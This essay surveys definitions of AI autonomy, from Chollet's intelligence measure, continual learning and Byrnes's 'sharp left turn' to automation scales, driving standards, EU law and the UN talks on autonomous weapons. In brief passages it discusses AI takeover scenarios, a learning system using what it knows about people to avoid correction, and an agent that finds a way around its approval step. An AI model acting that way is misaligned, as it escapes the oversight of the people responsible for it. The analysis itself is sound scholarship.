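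Chollet objected that AI researchers had been measuring skill. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but researchers learned very little about human thought from it, because chess turned out to be solvable by methods that work only for similar board games. Systems that learn from data are not necessarily better. Chollet describes a program that stores past situations with the right action for each, then responds to a new situation by copying the action from the most similar old one. With unlimited data, this program could master any video game. Developers can therefore increase a program's skill through built-in knowledge or training data, and a fair test has to control for both.

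Leaving aside some averaging over tasks and courses of training, each task contributes the following amount to a system's intelligence:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Value is how much the person doing the measuring cares about the task. Skill is how well the finished program performs. The other three quantities are each a fraction of the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough.

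Prior knowledge is the share of that program that the system's initial state already supplies. Irrelevant knowledge hardly counts, so knowing a great deal about birds barely lowers a system's score in a test of chess. Experience is the relevant information the system receives in training that is still new to it. Repeating a lesson therefore adds to the experience of a slow learner that still needs it, but not to that of a fast learner that has already learned it.

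Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program needed for a task that is still missing once one has both the initial system and the simplest program that does perfectly in training. Chollet uses labelled points on a line to show why a system needs more than the simplest rule that fits its training data to prepare for an uncertain future. Suppose a system learns that the point at −0.75 is "false" and the point at 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if greater than zero", but it fails when a new point at −0.1 is labelled "true". A longer program that stores both old points and copies the label of the nearer one would have succeeded.

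A program can have high skill but low intelligence, as an invented example shows. Two programs learn an unfamiliar card game, and both end up winning 80 games out of 100. The shortest program that plays this well is 1,000 bits long. Before they started, engineers gave one program, Crammer, the equivalent of 800 of those bits and the other, Quick, 100.

| | Crammer | Quick |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 80 | 80 |
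| Prior knowledge | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience) | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Skill × that ratio | 8 | 120 |

Quick scores fifteen times as high as Crammer, although they would look equal to a spectator who watched only the games. If the engineers gave Crammer the entire solution, its prior knowledge would rise to 1 and its generalisation difficulty would fall to 0, because no part of the solution would be missing. Its score would then be 0 however many games it won.

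On this view, intelligence belongs to the system that learns, not to the trained neural network it produces. Chollet calls the learner the "intelligent system" and its product the "skill program". For example, a training algorithm for games is an intelligent system, and the finished network that plays one of them is a skill program. He describes the skill program as a frozen version of the system's abilities. He considers a program that merely records an engineer's solution no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

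A language model with fixed weights may still have some intelligence by this measure. Chollet allows a skill program to have working memory and to adapt to new situations within its task. He also presents the separation between the skill program and the system that generates it as a conceptual device, and notes that in practice the whole system keeps adapting during a test. A model that works out an unfamiliar game within one session can therefore count as a learning system whose state is the text of the session. The formula can then measure how efficiently the model learns, but it does not determine where to draw the boundary of the system.

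In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, one speaker doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to acquiring skills efficiently, but finds it hard to deny that doing so is a sign of intelligence. A bigger gap for judging safety is that Chollet assumes the system is trying to produce skilled programs and doesn't explain why it would. A high score on his measure would show that a system can quickly become good at new things, but not what it would use those skills for.

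### From having learned to still learning

Turing's child machine is educated first and can then be put to work. Language models have arguably been educated in the same way, through pre-training and post-training. If learning of this kind is enough for autonomy, present models may already be autonomous. In the recent form of the view, a system must also keep learning from its own experience while it works.

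David Silver, who led the development of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued for this view in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They thought AI was running out of useful human data to imitate, and that imitation could not take it far beyond what people already know. They wanted agents to have one long stream of experience instead of short, separate conversations. These agents would act in the world, observe the results, and get their rewards from measured outcomes, such as a user's resting heart rate, rather than from a person's opinion of their plans. Their evidence included AlphaProof, a mathematical system that began with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated about a hundred million more by trial and error, using a proof checker to test its attempts.

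Sutton was blunter in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. In his view, a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen. It has no goal in the world, so the consequences of its answer cannot count as evidence that the answer was wrong, and it does not change when its predictions fail. He thought understanding how a squirrel learns would take researchers most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

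Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, accepted part of this when Patel interviewed him the following month. He listed the lack of continual learning among several problems that still kept agents from doing the work of an employee, and guessed that solving them all would take about ten years. He compared a model's weights to a hazy memory of its training data, and its context window to working memory. People seem to turn some of the day's events into lasting memory when they sleep, and he saw no equivalent in language models. But he disagreed with Sutton about imitation. Animals inherit a great deal from evolution, and Karpathy regarded pre-training as a crude, practical substitute for it.

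This disagreement affects how the textbook definition applies. Russell and Norvig count what evolution gave the beetle as built-in knowledge. If pre-training resembles evolution, then almost everything a language model does comes from built-in knowledge and the model has little autonomy, whereas if pre-training resembles a childhood, the same behaviour comes from experience. The definition doesn't settle which comparison is right, because it assumes a designer who knows things and an agent that later finds things out, and pre-training fits neither description well.

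Patel had made the practical complaint in an essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He had tried using language models for routine work such as editing transcripts, and found them reasonably good on the first day but no better afterwards. He argued that people are valuable at work mostly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements. He compared using a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next, who has never touched the instrument, and he thought no instructions would be good enough. He granted that a model can come to understand his preferences during a session, but said it loses that understanding when the session ends.

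Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave Patel a different answer in a February 2026 interview. He said that continual learning might turn out not to be a barrier, because broad training already gives models more general knowledge than any new employee has, and a long enough context could supply the details of a particular job. He considered longer contexts an engineering problem, not a scientific one. He added that Anthropic was also working on continual learning.

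How useful a long context is depends on the job. A million tokens, the pieces of words that models process, is about 750,000 words of English, or some 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. That is a lot for a new employee's first week but little compared with ten years in one office. Compaction and notes files extend the limit by keeping summaries, so the agent improves only if the summaries retain the right things. Amodei's answer is therefore more convincing for knowledge that people can write down, such as which supplier always invoices late, than for skill that comes only with practice, such as playing the saxophone.

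### Byrnes's "autonomous learning"

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, requires something more specific than the ability to remember things while working. In *“Sharp Left Turn” Discourse* (2025), he describes mathematicians who are locked in a building for a month with pens and paper and come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody has given them new data. Byrnes calls the ability to learn in this way autonomous learning.

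He divides it into three ingredients. Generation produces new ideas. Selection keeps the better ones. Open-ended accumulation builds further ideas on those, with no fixed end point. Science has the same structure, and so does evolution, with variations in place of ideas.

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, also learned autonomously within each of these games. Byrnes explains that in chess it had a built-in simulator that determined with certainty which moves were legal and when a game had ended in checkmate, so it could produce and judge its own training data indefinitely. Software that checks formal proofs makes something similar possible in mathematics. But no such checker exists for military strategy, law or running a business. Human mathematicians developed their subject without one, because they could tell whether an idea was plausible and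 fitted with the rest of what they knew. Byrnes calls this ability discernment, and stresses that it improves with practice even when nobody supplies the right answers.

Quintin Pope, another writer on AI safety, had described part of this condition when he said that an agent can improve itself in a subject if it is better at recognising good work than at producing it. Pope also suggested that an AI would need new data from outside, such as laboratory results, to advance very fast. Byrnes disagrees about the data, comparing evidence to fuel and discernment to an engine and steering wheel, because someone has to decide which experiment is worth doing and what the result means. He also says that in many sciences the necessary data is already in papers that nobody has analysed well.

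A cynic might answer that people have made hardly any progress in the subjects without a checker, such as moral philosophy and economics. Byrnes thinks this is partly true but overstated. In any case, the objection concerns how a system selects its ideas, and one that selected them entirely by experiment would still have all three ingredients.

Byrnes accepts that language models can judge ideas and says they often notice their own mistakes in the middle of a problem. But he thought that, when he wrote, they lacked selection that accumulates. A person who realises that a belief is wrong can remove it for good, and a scientific community deletes refuted ideas from its textbooks before teaching the next generation. Byrnes thought that the public models of the time could accumulate such corrections only during training by their developers or within the context window, which he considered far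 more limited than weight updating. He warned more than once that this claim might soon be out of date.

Anthropic's "dreaming" feature has agents review their recent work and keep selected memories, so it involves both selection and accumulation. It is not clear that this process is open-ended. An agent can use notes to record which tests need a database restart, but for a new branch of mathematics it would need notes that change how it understands everything else it reads.

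Another reply is that human knowledge did not grow within single lifetimes either. Each generation taught the next, and a company could likewise train its next model on what the current one has found out. Byrnes doubts that language models would improve much this way, because a model's conclusions include mistakes, and training on them would make the next version more confident of those mistakes. Over many rounds, the models would get worse. This objection seems strong where nothing outside the model checks its conclusions, but weaker in programming or engineering, where a bad idea usually fails a test.

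### Opposite conclusions about safety

The claim that present AI systems do not really learn can be used to argue that they are safe. The argument assumes that an AI could overpower humanity only if it could keep working out things nobody had taught it. If present systems cannot do this, they cannot overpower humanity, and people can treat them as tools. Chollet makes an argument of this kind in his 2022 essay.

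Byrnes could accept both premises, and he is one of the more pessimistic people in the field. He has put the probability of catastrophe at about 90 percent, with many caveats about what that number means. He expects the greatest danger to come from a later kind of AI that learns the way the human brain does, and he does not think the good behaviour of today's language models is much evidence about how that later AI will behave.

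Byrnes's reasons concern what happens when an AI keeps learning without supervision. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the phrase "sharp left turn" for a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to new fields while its good behaviour does not. Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky based this on human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and people developed an appetite for sex, but they later invented contraception and could have sex without having children. Byrnes restates the argument in terms of his three ingredients. A system that keeps building on its own discoveries creates options that did not exist when its developers trained and tested it. Its abilities carry over to the new situation because its false beliefs are still corrected when its predictions fail, but nothing corrects its goals in the same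 way.

Byrnes accepts only part of the argument. He thinks evolution is a poor analogy for training an AI, and he sets out the opposite case, that good behaviour might extend further than ability. He believes the two sides disagree partly because they imagine different amounts of human supervision. He is still mostly pessimistic.

Patel also combines doubt about present systems with concern about later ones. In his essay, he expected slower progress than many people in the industry did, because present systems do not learn on the job. But copies of an AI that could do so could work in every part of the economy and pool what they learned, which human employees cannot do. He thought such a system might quickly become a superintelligence even without further advances in its algorithms. Sutton, who thinks even less of language models than Patel does, told him in their interview that he expected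 digital intelligence to succeed humanity eventually, and that people could regard this as a success.

So even if its premises are true, the reassuring argument depends on how long AI will lack open-ended learning and on whether overpowering humanity is the only danger at issue. If that ability is decades away, treating AI as a tool may be reasonable for most decisions people have to make now, but if a laboratory could add it to an existing product in a year, the same premises are a reason to hurry with precautions. Some other dangers do not depend on the ability at all, since an agent can delete a company's records without open-ended learning.

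Learning might also make machines safer. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents acting alone for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene. But they point out that an agent with fixed behaviour may not notice when its surroundings change, whereas one that learns could adapt to a broken part, or recognise that its actions are upsetting people and stop. Developers could also correct a badly chosen reward gradually as they saw its effects. This argument applies the lesson of the dung beetle to safety, and it is a good argument where the danger is a mistake. It is less reassuring about a system that has learned what upsets people and uses this to avoid correction.

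## The view that autonomy means acting without human approval

Many textbook authors, engineers and governments use "autonomy" only to mean acting without human approval. On this view, a machine that follows hand-written rules can be just as autonomous as one that learns from experience. The definition reflects a concern with what a system can do before anyone checks its work, such as when an engineer leaves a coding agent running overnight.

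### Poole and Mackworth's definition

*Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook (2023), defines an autonomous agent as one that "acts in the world without human intervention". A semi-autonomous agent has a person in the loop, who may tell it about its surroundings or carry out the task for it. Researchers who built software agents in the 1990s used similar definitions, and some added that the agent must have some control over its own internal state.

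Poole and Mackworth treat an agent as a black box, describing it by its inputs and outputs. Its behaviour depends on its prior knowledge, what it senses, its past experience, its goals and the actions open to it. Learning can affect what an autonomous agent does, but an agent can be autonomous without it. Russell and Norvig, by contrast, call an agent autonomous only to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour.

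The two textbooks therefore classify some machines in opposite ways. A thermostat senses the temperature and switches a heater on or off without human intervention, so it is autonomous by Poole and Mackworth's definition but not by Russell and Norvig's. Conversely, a diagnostic program that keeps learning but relies on a doctor to act on its advice would be at most semi-autonomous for Poole and Mackworth.

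Goals are also a separate matter in their account. An agent often has its designer's preferences, though it can sometimes acquire goals while running. An earlier edition of *Foundations of Computational Agents* counts worms, thermostats, companies and countries as agents and judges them all by their actions. Judging agents this way makes the definition easy to apply, since an observer can check whether anyone approves a machine's actions without first deciding what counts as learning.

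Murphy traces this usage to mechanical engineering, where a governor is a part that regulates a machine, such as the device that slows a steam engine when it runs too fast. Roboticists took "self-governing" in this sense, so calling a robot autonomous does not imply political independence, or even that the robot can do the entire job.

"Without human intervention" still needs a limit, because people build every machine and usually switch it on. Even starting a coding agent is an intervention. Autonomy depends on which decisions people leave to the machine once it is running, and engineers have developed scales to describe this.

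### Levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale of automation for controlling undersea vehicles from a distance. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI agents by risk, treats this scale as the origin of those now in use. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published the best-known version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000). Its levels of decision-making are, in slightly simplified wording:

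1. The person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action before it goes ahead.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
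9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

Level 6 is the first level at which the computer can act without human approval. If the person has fallen asleep, a computer at level 5 does nothing, while a computer at level 6 goes ahead. The overnight coding agent works at about level 8, because it keeps a record that the engineer can read but does not report every command.

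Parasuraman and his colleagues applied levels of automation separately to four kinds of work: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A program for air traffic controllers could track every aircraft and predict which two will pass too close, yet leave the controller to choose a new course and radio it to the pilot. This program is highly automated in the first two kinds of work and hardly at all in the others, so a single level for the whole program would be misleading.

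They advised designers to choose levels of automation by their effects on people, such as changes in workload, awareness of the situation and loss of skill, and by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. For air traffic control, they recommended high levels of automation for handling information, but for making decisions only where the risk was low. None of the levels depends on whether the computer learns.

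A person may be unable to perform the role that the scale gives them. Wiener made a similar point about off switches, and Murphy uses the term "out of the loop" for an operator who may be unable to react in time or work out what a robot has been doing. If an operator has two seconds to veto a decision that takes a minute to understand, the system is formally at level 6 but works almost like one at level 7.

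### Why the driving standard avoids "autonomous"

The engineering association SAE International publishes J3016, the standard classification of driving automation, which has six levels, from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises constantly. At level 3, the car does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when the car signals. At level 4, nobody needs to take over as long as the car stays within its intended conditions, such as one city in good weather. At level 5, the car can drive wherever a person reasonably could.

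These levels describe how driver and machine divide the work, which is what the functional view is about, but the 2021 edition of J3016 lists "autonomous" among the terms to avoid. J3016 explains that researchers used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, and that the public then broadened it until it meant little more than "automated". Some people apply it only to level 5 and others to every level. The word also does not show whether a car depends on outside help. The standard calls a car cooperative rather than autonomous if it needs data from other vehicles or a control centre for important functions.

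J3016's other reason for rejecting the word "autonomous" is that autonomy means self-government in law, whereas even the most advanced driving system follows algorithms and its users' commands. This objection concerns goal autonomy, and the one about outside help concerns a kind of self-sufficiency. Neither concerns operational autonomy, which the levels already describe, so J3016 can do without the word. Experiments can test how the names of driving systems affect drivers' beliefs.

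### Autonomy as a design choice

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang apply a similar scale to language-model agents and name its five levels after the user's role. An operator plans the work and asks the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any time. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. The agent contacts an approver only when it encounters a risk that requires permission, and an observer can only monitor the agent.

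They illustrate the scale with one agent and one request, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022. The model, tools and computer stay the same at every level. At the first level, the agent suggests search terms when the user opens a browser. At the second, it drafts a plan that the user edits, and the two divide the reading and data analysis. At the third, it runs the project and asks which topics to examine more closely. The user can pause it or ask for changes, but may be unable to take direct control.

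Since only the division of work changes between these versions, Feng and his colleagues conclude that developers decide how much autonomy an agent has, and that autonomy does not follow automatically from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can still work alone on a simple task. Feng and his colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves, for other developers and agents to use.

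Other scales link capability and autonomy. According to Lassiter and Bent, Morris and colleagues (2023) expect higher levels of autonomy to become possible as general capabilities grow, and most evaluations of autonomy rely on tests of capability. The two can still be separate properties if capability limits how much autonomy is sensible but doesn't determine how much a developer grants. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies this distinction by having assessors first rate what an agent can do, then use that rating as evidence when deciding how much autonomy to allow it. The most autonomy allowed for a "junior operator", a category that includes some coding tools, is one level below the maximum for advanced coding agents.

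Feng and his colleagues count anyone who makes the initial request as a user, whether human or AI. An agent that asks another AI system to approve each step could therefore rank low on their autonomy scale even if no person approves anything. Their definition is also based on how an agent is designed to operate, so an agent that found a way around its approval step would keep the same level on the scale even though it was acting without approval. Anyone who uses the scale to judge danger has to check separately who gives the approvals and whether the agent waits for them.

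### Learning in the EU and UK definitions

Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act defines the AI systems its rules cover. Such a system operates with "varying levels of autonomy", "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A recital, part of the explanatory text before the articles, describes adaptiveness as a self-learning ability that lets a system change while in use.

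The European Commission explained in its February 2025 guidelines on this definition that "may" makes adaptiveness optional. A system can count as AI even if it cannot learn after release, so a language model with fixed weights is not excluded from the Act on that ground. A system need not have learned before release either, because the recital also covers systems that reason from knowledge that people have encoded. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but on this point the guidelines follow the plain meaning of the text.

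The autonomy condition is also easy to meet. According to the guidelines, it excludes systems that work only with full manual human involvement. A program whose user types in every input can still qualify if it produces an output that nobody specified exactly. A chatbot that waits for each question and does nothing else would meet this condition, although it is not autonomous in the sense of working unsupervised. The inference requirement excludes more software, since the recital rules out systems that only execute rules defined solely by people.

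The British government used similar words differently in its 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It declined to give AI a fixed legal definition and asked regulators to look for two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy. Adaptivity makes a system's reasoning hard to explain. Autonomy makes it hard to assign responsibility, because some systems make decisions without a person's express intent or continuing control.

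Neither the British nor the European definition requires a system to keep learning in use. The British white paper describes adaptive systems as ones that developers train "once or continually" and that often develop abilities their programmers did not foresee, so training before release is enough. A model with fixed weights has adaptivity in the British sense even if it has no adaptiveness in the European one.

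### National definitions of autonomous weapons

The most influential functional definition for weapons is in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, even if it then guides itself to them.

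This definition covers weapons that have existed for decades and don't need to learn anything in use. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships, can detect and shoot down incoming missiles in its automatic mode, because sailors would often have no time to approve each burst. Israel's Harpy drone circles over an area and dives onto a radar when it detects one.

The British defence ministry defined autonomy much more strictly. In 2011 it wrote that an autonomous system must be able to understand a situation as well as a human can. Its 2017 doctrine required a system to understand higher-level intent and direction, and to choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. The ministry classed machines that follow predefined rules as automated. It added that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. Nobody had such a machine at the time,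 so this was an easy promise to make.

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence criticised this definition in its April 2018 report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* The committee found that the wording differed from most other governments' definitions, and thought this made an international agreement harder to reach. It asked the government to adopt a definition closer to the rest of the world's within eight months, but the government refused. In December 2023, another Lords committee found that the government had no operational definition of autonomous weapons and asked it to adopt one.

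China's 2018 paper for the United Nations talks was even more restrictive. It listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons: lethality, no human intervention or control throughout the task, no way to stop the weapon once it has started, indiscriminate effect, and "evolution". Evolution means that the weapon learns by interacting with its environment and expands its abilities beyond human expectations. This is the clearest case of an official definition that requires an autonomous weapon to learn from experience.

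On a plain reading, the three definitions classify familiar weapons as follows.

| Weapon | US, 2023 | UK, 2017 | China, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Autonomous | Automated | Outside: the crew can stop it and it does not learn |
| Harpy | Autonomous | Automated | Outside: it looks only for radars and does not learn |
| Missile that homes in on a tank chosen by a soldier | Semi-autonomous | Automated | Outside: a person chose the target |
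| Remotely flown drone whose crew chooses each target | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Outside: a crew controls it |
| Anti-personnel landmine | Outside: the directive exempts mines | Automated | Outside: it does not learn |

In April 2018 China also told the talks that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. Under China's definition, that ban would not have affected any weapon in the table. Many landmines meet the first four conditions and fall outside the definition only because they do not learn. A definition that requires learning can be useful for discussing future weapons, but a government that adopts one may not regulate any of the weapons that now kill people without an operator's approval.

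### The United Nations talks

States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems worked on elements of a possible agreement. Its *Rolling text*, a draft from December 2025, described such a weapon as a functionally integrated combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. This description did not require artificial intelligence or learning.

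Delegates spent much of their last week on the exceptions. According to an unofficial transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), South Korea wanted the opening sentence to mention lethal force, but Panama objected that "lethal" has no basis in the law of war, which also protects people from injury and civilian objects from damage. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a compromise the chair offered in 2025, which kept "lethal" in the name but made clear that a weapon still counts when someone uses it only to injure people or destroy objects.

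States also disagreed about weapons that people aim before firing. The draft excluded attacks on a "specific group of targets" that people had chosen. Bangladesh feared that a weapon could then choose its own targets within a broad category, and preferred "a group of specific targets". Ireland pointed out that an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon travels. If a missile takes an hour to reach a column of tanks, the tanks may have left and ambulances may be on the road instead.

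On the last evening, according to another unofficial United Nations transcript, the chair recorded the group's understanding of these words. The definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function. A "specific group" means one that the people carrying out the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. A system that decides which objects to attack within a general class still meets the definition. The definition would therefore cover a drone sent to find any tank in a valley, but not a missile fired at one tank column. It would also cover the Phalanx and the Harpy, since each picks its own target from a class.

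Sari (2026), a legal paper on target selection by autonomous weapons, supports Ireland's concern. Sari argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object the weapon attacks. An operator who activates a weapon before it has found its target therefore cannot complete verification at that moment.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 5 September 2026. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report, gives the agreed definition as one or more weapons that can work together to find, select and strike a target with force, without human intervention. This definition does not require the weapons to be able to learn. China nevertheless welcomed the report at a meeting the following week, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. China may still hold to its 2018 list, because the text is a working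 description that states are free to change. Turkey insisted on this before joining the consensus.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the report significantly weaker than earlier drafts, and named Russia and the United States among the states responsible. The report kept a requirement of human control and judgement, but no longer mentions ethical considerations or the predictability and explainability of weapons. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report, adds that Russia and the United States favour national guidelines over binding international rules.

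The treaty's parties took up the report at a review conference in November. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. It gives government experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). At the end of 2026, states had an agreed working definition based on function, but no treaty that used it.

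### Thermostats and landmines

Critics of the functional view can object that it makes the word "autonomous" almost meaningless. Thermostats turn on the heating and landmines explode without human approval. If both are autonomous, calling AI autonomous does not identify anything new about it.

Defenders can accept the result for thermostats, since Poole and Mackworth already count them as agents. Lawmakers have usually narrowed their definitions instead. The European requirement of inference excludes a thermostat that only follows a fixed rule. The American directive exempts mines, but the International Committee of the Red Cross has described them as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Under the United Nations text, it is unclear whether a mine that responds to pressure "identifies" or "selects" anyone. States already have separate rules for mines, so the answer matters less in practice than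 it might seem.

The landmine is hard to reconcile with the view that autonomy without learning is harmless. It never learns, but it can kill a farmer decades after a war because nobody has to approve the explosion. A thermostat is less dangerous because all it can do is switch a heater on or off.

A better reply may be that danger depends partly on autonomy and partly on the range of actions available to the system, which Feng and his colleagues call agency. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for advice has more agency and less autonomy.

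*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) also treats whether an action can be undone as part of agency. Suppose an agent edits documents in a folder that keeps every earlier version. A person can reverse its mistakes in the morning, so letting it work overnight is a small risk. Another agent can permanently delete customer records but must ask before each deletion. Approval may prevent some mistakes, but if a tired employee approves the wrong deletion, the record cannot be recovered.

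However, a list of an agent's tools can understate what it can do. A command line lets an agent write and run new programs, so nobody can list in advance everything it might do. A landmine, by contrast, has one effect and a known trigger, and people can fence off a minefield. To judge what a general-purpose agent will do with a command line, its developers need evidence about how it chooses among possible actions, including whether it learns.

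Under the functional view, people can still ask for that evidence. The 2025 draft for the weapons talks defined the weapons by what they do, but one of its safeguards was to stop a weapon from using real-time machine learning to significantly change the limits of its own mission. The draft treated learning as a reason for precautions, though not as a test of which weapons the rules covered.

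## The argument that software needs human maintenance

Some writers find it reassuring that most software needs far more care than a landmine, which can still explode after decades in the ground. They argue that if AI systems are software, and software fails unless people keep repairing it, then an AI that got rid of people or escaped from them would not last long.

Supporters rarely set out the whole argument, but it needs roughly these steps:

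1. The world in which a program works keeps changing.
2. A program that stays the same fits that world less and less well, and eventually fails.
3. AI systems are programs of this kind.
4. The repairs that keep programs working come from people, and AI systems cannot make them for themselves.
5. Therefore, AI systems without people would soon stop working.

The conclusion is that AI is not self-sufficient. Anyone who infers from this that AI cannot be a lasting danger on its own must also assume that a system that soon stops working cannot do permanent damage first.

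### Why software needs upkeep

The best support for the first two premises comes from Meir Lehman, a computer scientist who studied how IBM's programmers worked in the late 1960s. He formulated a law of continuing change in 1974. In the 1980 wording, which Rickard quotes in *Laws of Software Evolution*, a program that reflects some outside reality "undergoes continual change or becomes progressively less useful" until replacing it is cheaper. Lehman (1980) reported in *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* that about 70 percent of American spending on programs in 1977 went to maintenance and about 30 percent to development.

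The law does not cover every program. In *Evolution in Software and Related Areas*, Lehman and Ramil distinguish programs that solve a fully specified abstract problem from programs that operate in the real world. A program that finds the largest number dividing two others can be finished for good, but a payroll program must be updated when governments change tax rates. Using a program also changes the activity it supports. A navigation app that sends drivers down a quiet street will soon make it busy, so the app's old estimate of the journey time will be wrong.

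Lehman and Ramil point out that software does not wear out. A ten-year-old program contains the same instructions as when it was new, but some of the assumptions behind them may have become false. They judge a program by whether users and other interested people still find it satisfactory, which is a much weaker test than whether it still runs.

David Parnas, another computer scientist, gave an example of the difference in *Software Aging* (1994). The first software product he built, in 1960, would still do its job perfectly if he could find the right Bendix computer, but nobody would want to use it. Lehman's law therefore supports only the first half of premise 2. Some programs stop abruptly, for example when a security certificate expires or a company withdraws an online service they rely on. Others keep working in a way that no longer suits anyone, and these can still cause harm.

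Parnas called this neglect "lack of movement" and described a second cause of aging, "ignorant surgery", in which programmers who do not understand the original design make changes that conflict with it. After many such changes, even the original designers no longer understand the program, and each repair takes longer and is more likely to introduce new faults. Early observers had documented systems in which each correction added more than one new error on average. Lehman and Ramil describe something similar in IBM's OS/360 operating system, which grew steadily for 19 releases, grew by an unusually large amount in the next, and then became unstable. Maintenance therefore takes understanding as well as labour, and an AI that repaired itself badly could fail sooner.

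But some of this work can be done without a person. Parnas described programs that fail to release memory they have finished with, which gradually slows the computer. He called this "kidney failure" and thought it fairly easy to cure with an automatic cleanup process.

The evidence for premise 3 comes from *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google. The paper found that systems that learn from data have all the maintenance problems of ordinary software, plus others of their own. In a mature system, as little as 5 percent of the code may do any machine learning, while the rest moves data in and out. The paper describes a shop that replaces its product numbers but lets its prediction system use both the old numbers and the new. A year later, someone deletes the code that supplies the old numbers, and the predictions for older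 products go wrong even though nobody has changed the learned part.

Language-model agents have a similar structure. A model's weights do not decay, but the program around it calls tools and websites that other people change. Because the outside world changes in real time, though, Sculley and colleagues thought it often worthwhile to build systems that respond to faults automatically, rather than leave all the upkeep to engineers answering alerts.

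### Lanier's robots and the planet of helpdesks

In *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000), Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, used the poor quality of software to argue against a set of beliefs about people and their future that he called "cybernetic totalism". Its adherents regarded people as patterns of information and expected computers to become ultra-intelligent masters of matter and life, perhaps around 2020. Lanier thought they had confused the ideal computers of theory with real ones.

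He accepted that hardware was improving exponentially, as Moore's law describes, but saw no such improvement in software, which he called the "Great Shame" of computer science. Ten years earlier, a program on his laptop had taken an hour to index his files. His new laptop was far faster, but the same job took all night, partly because disk capacity had grown faster than connection speeds.

Lanier's main explanation was brittleness. Software "breaks before it bends", so it has to be perfect in a world where most things are only approximately right. The problem gets worse as programs grow, because large programs contain more legacy code, old code that later programmers have to work around. Pieces written in different contexts turn out to be subtly incompatible. Programmers in a hurry also take shortcuts that make the next change harder, and Lanier suspected that machines writing code might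 do the same.

He based his joke about the end of the world on this. A new race of superintelligent robots is about to consume humanity when a Windows crash saves everyone. The robots linger, begging people to reboot them, although they know it would not help.

Lanier also considered the hope that software would escape its limits, for instance that a neural network running on Linux would grow until it could rewrite the operating system. He replied that in every known example, the parts of a system that can change quickly cannot change much. Germs, for example, soon evolve resistance to a drug but would need a very long time to evolve into owls.

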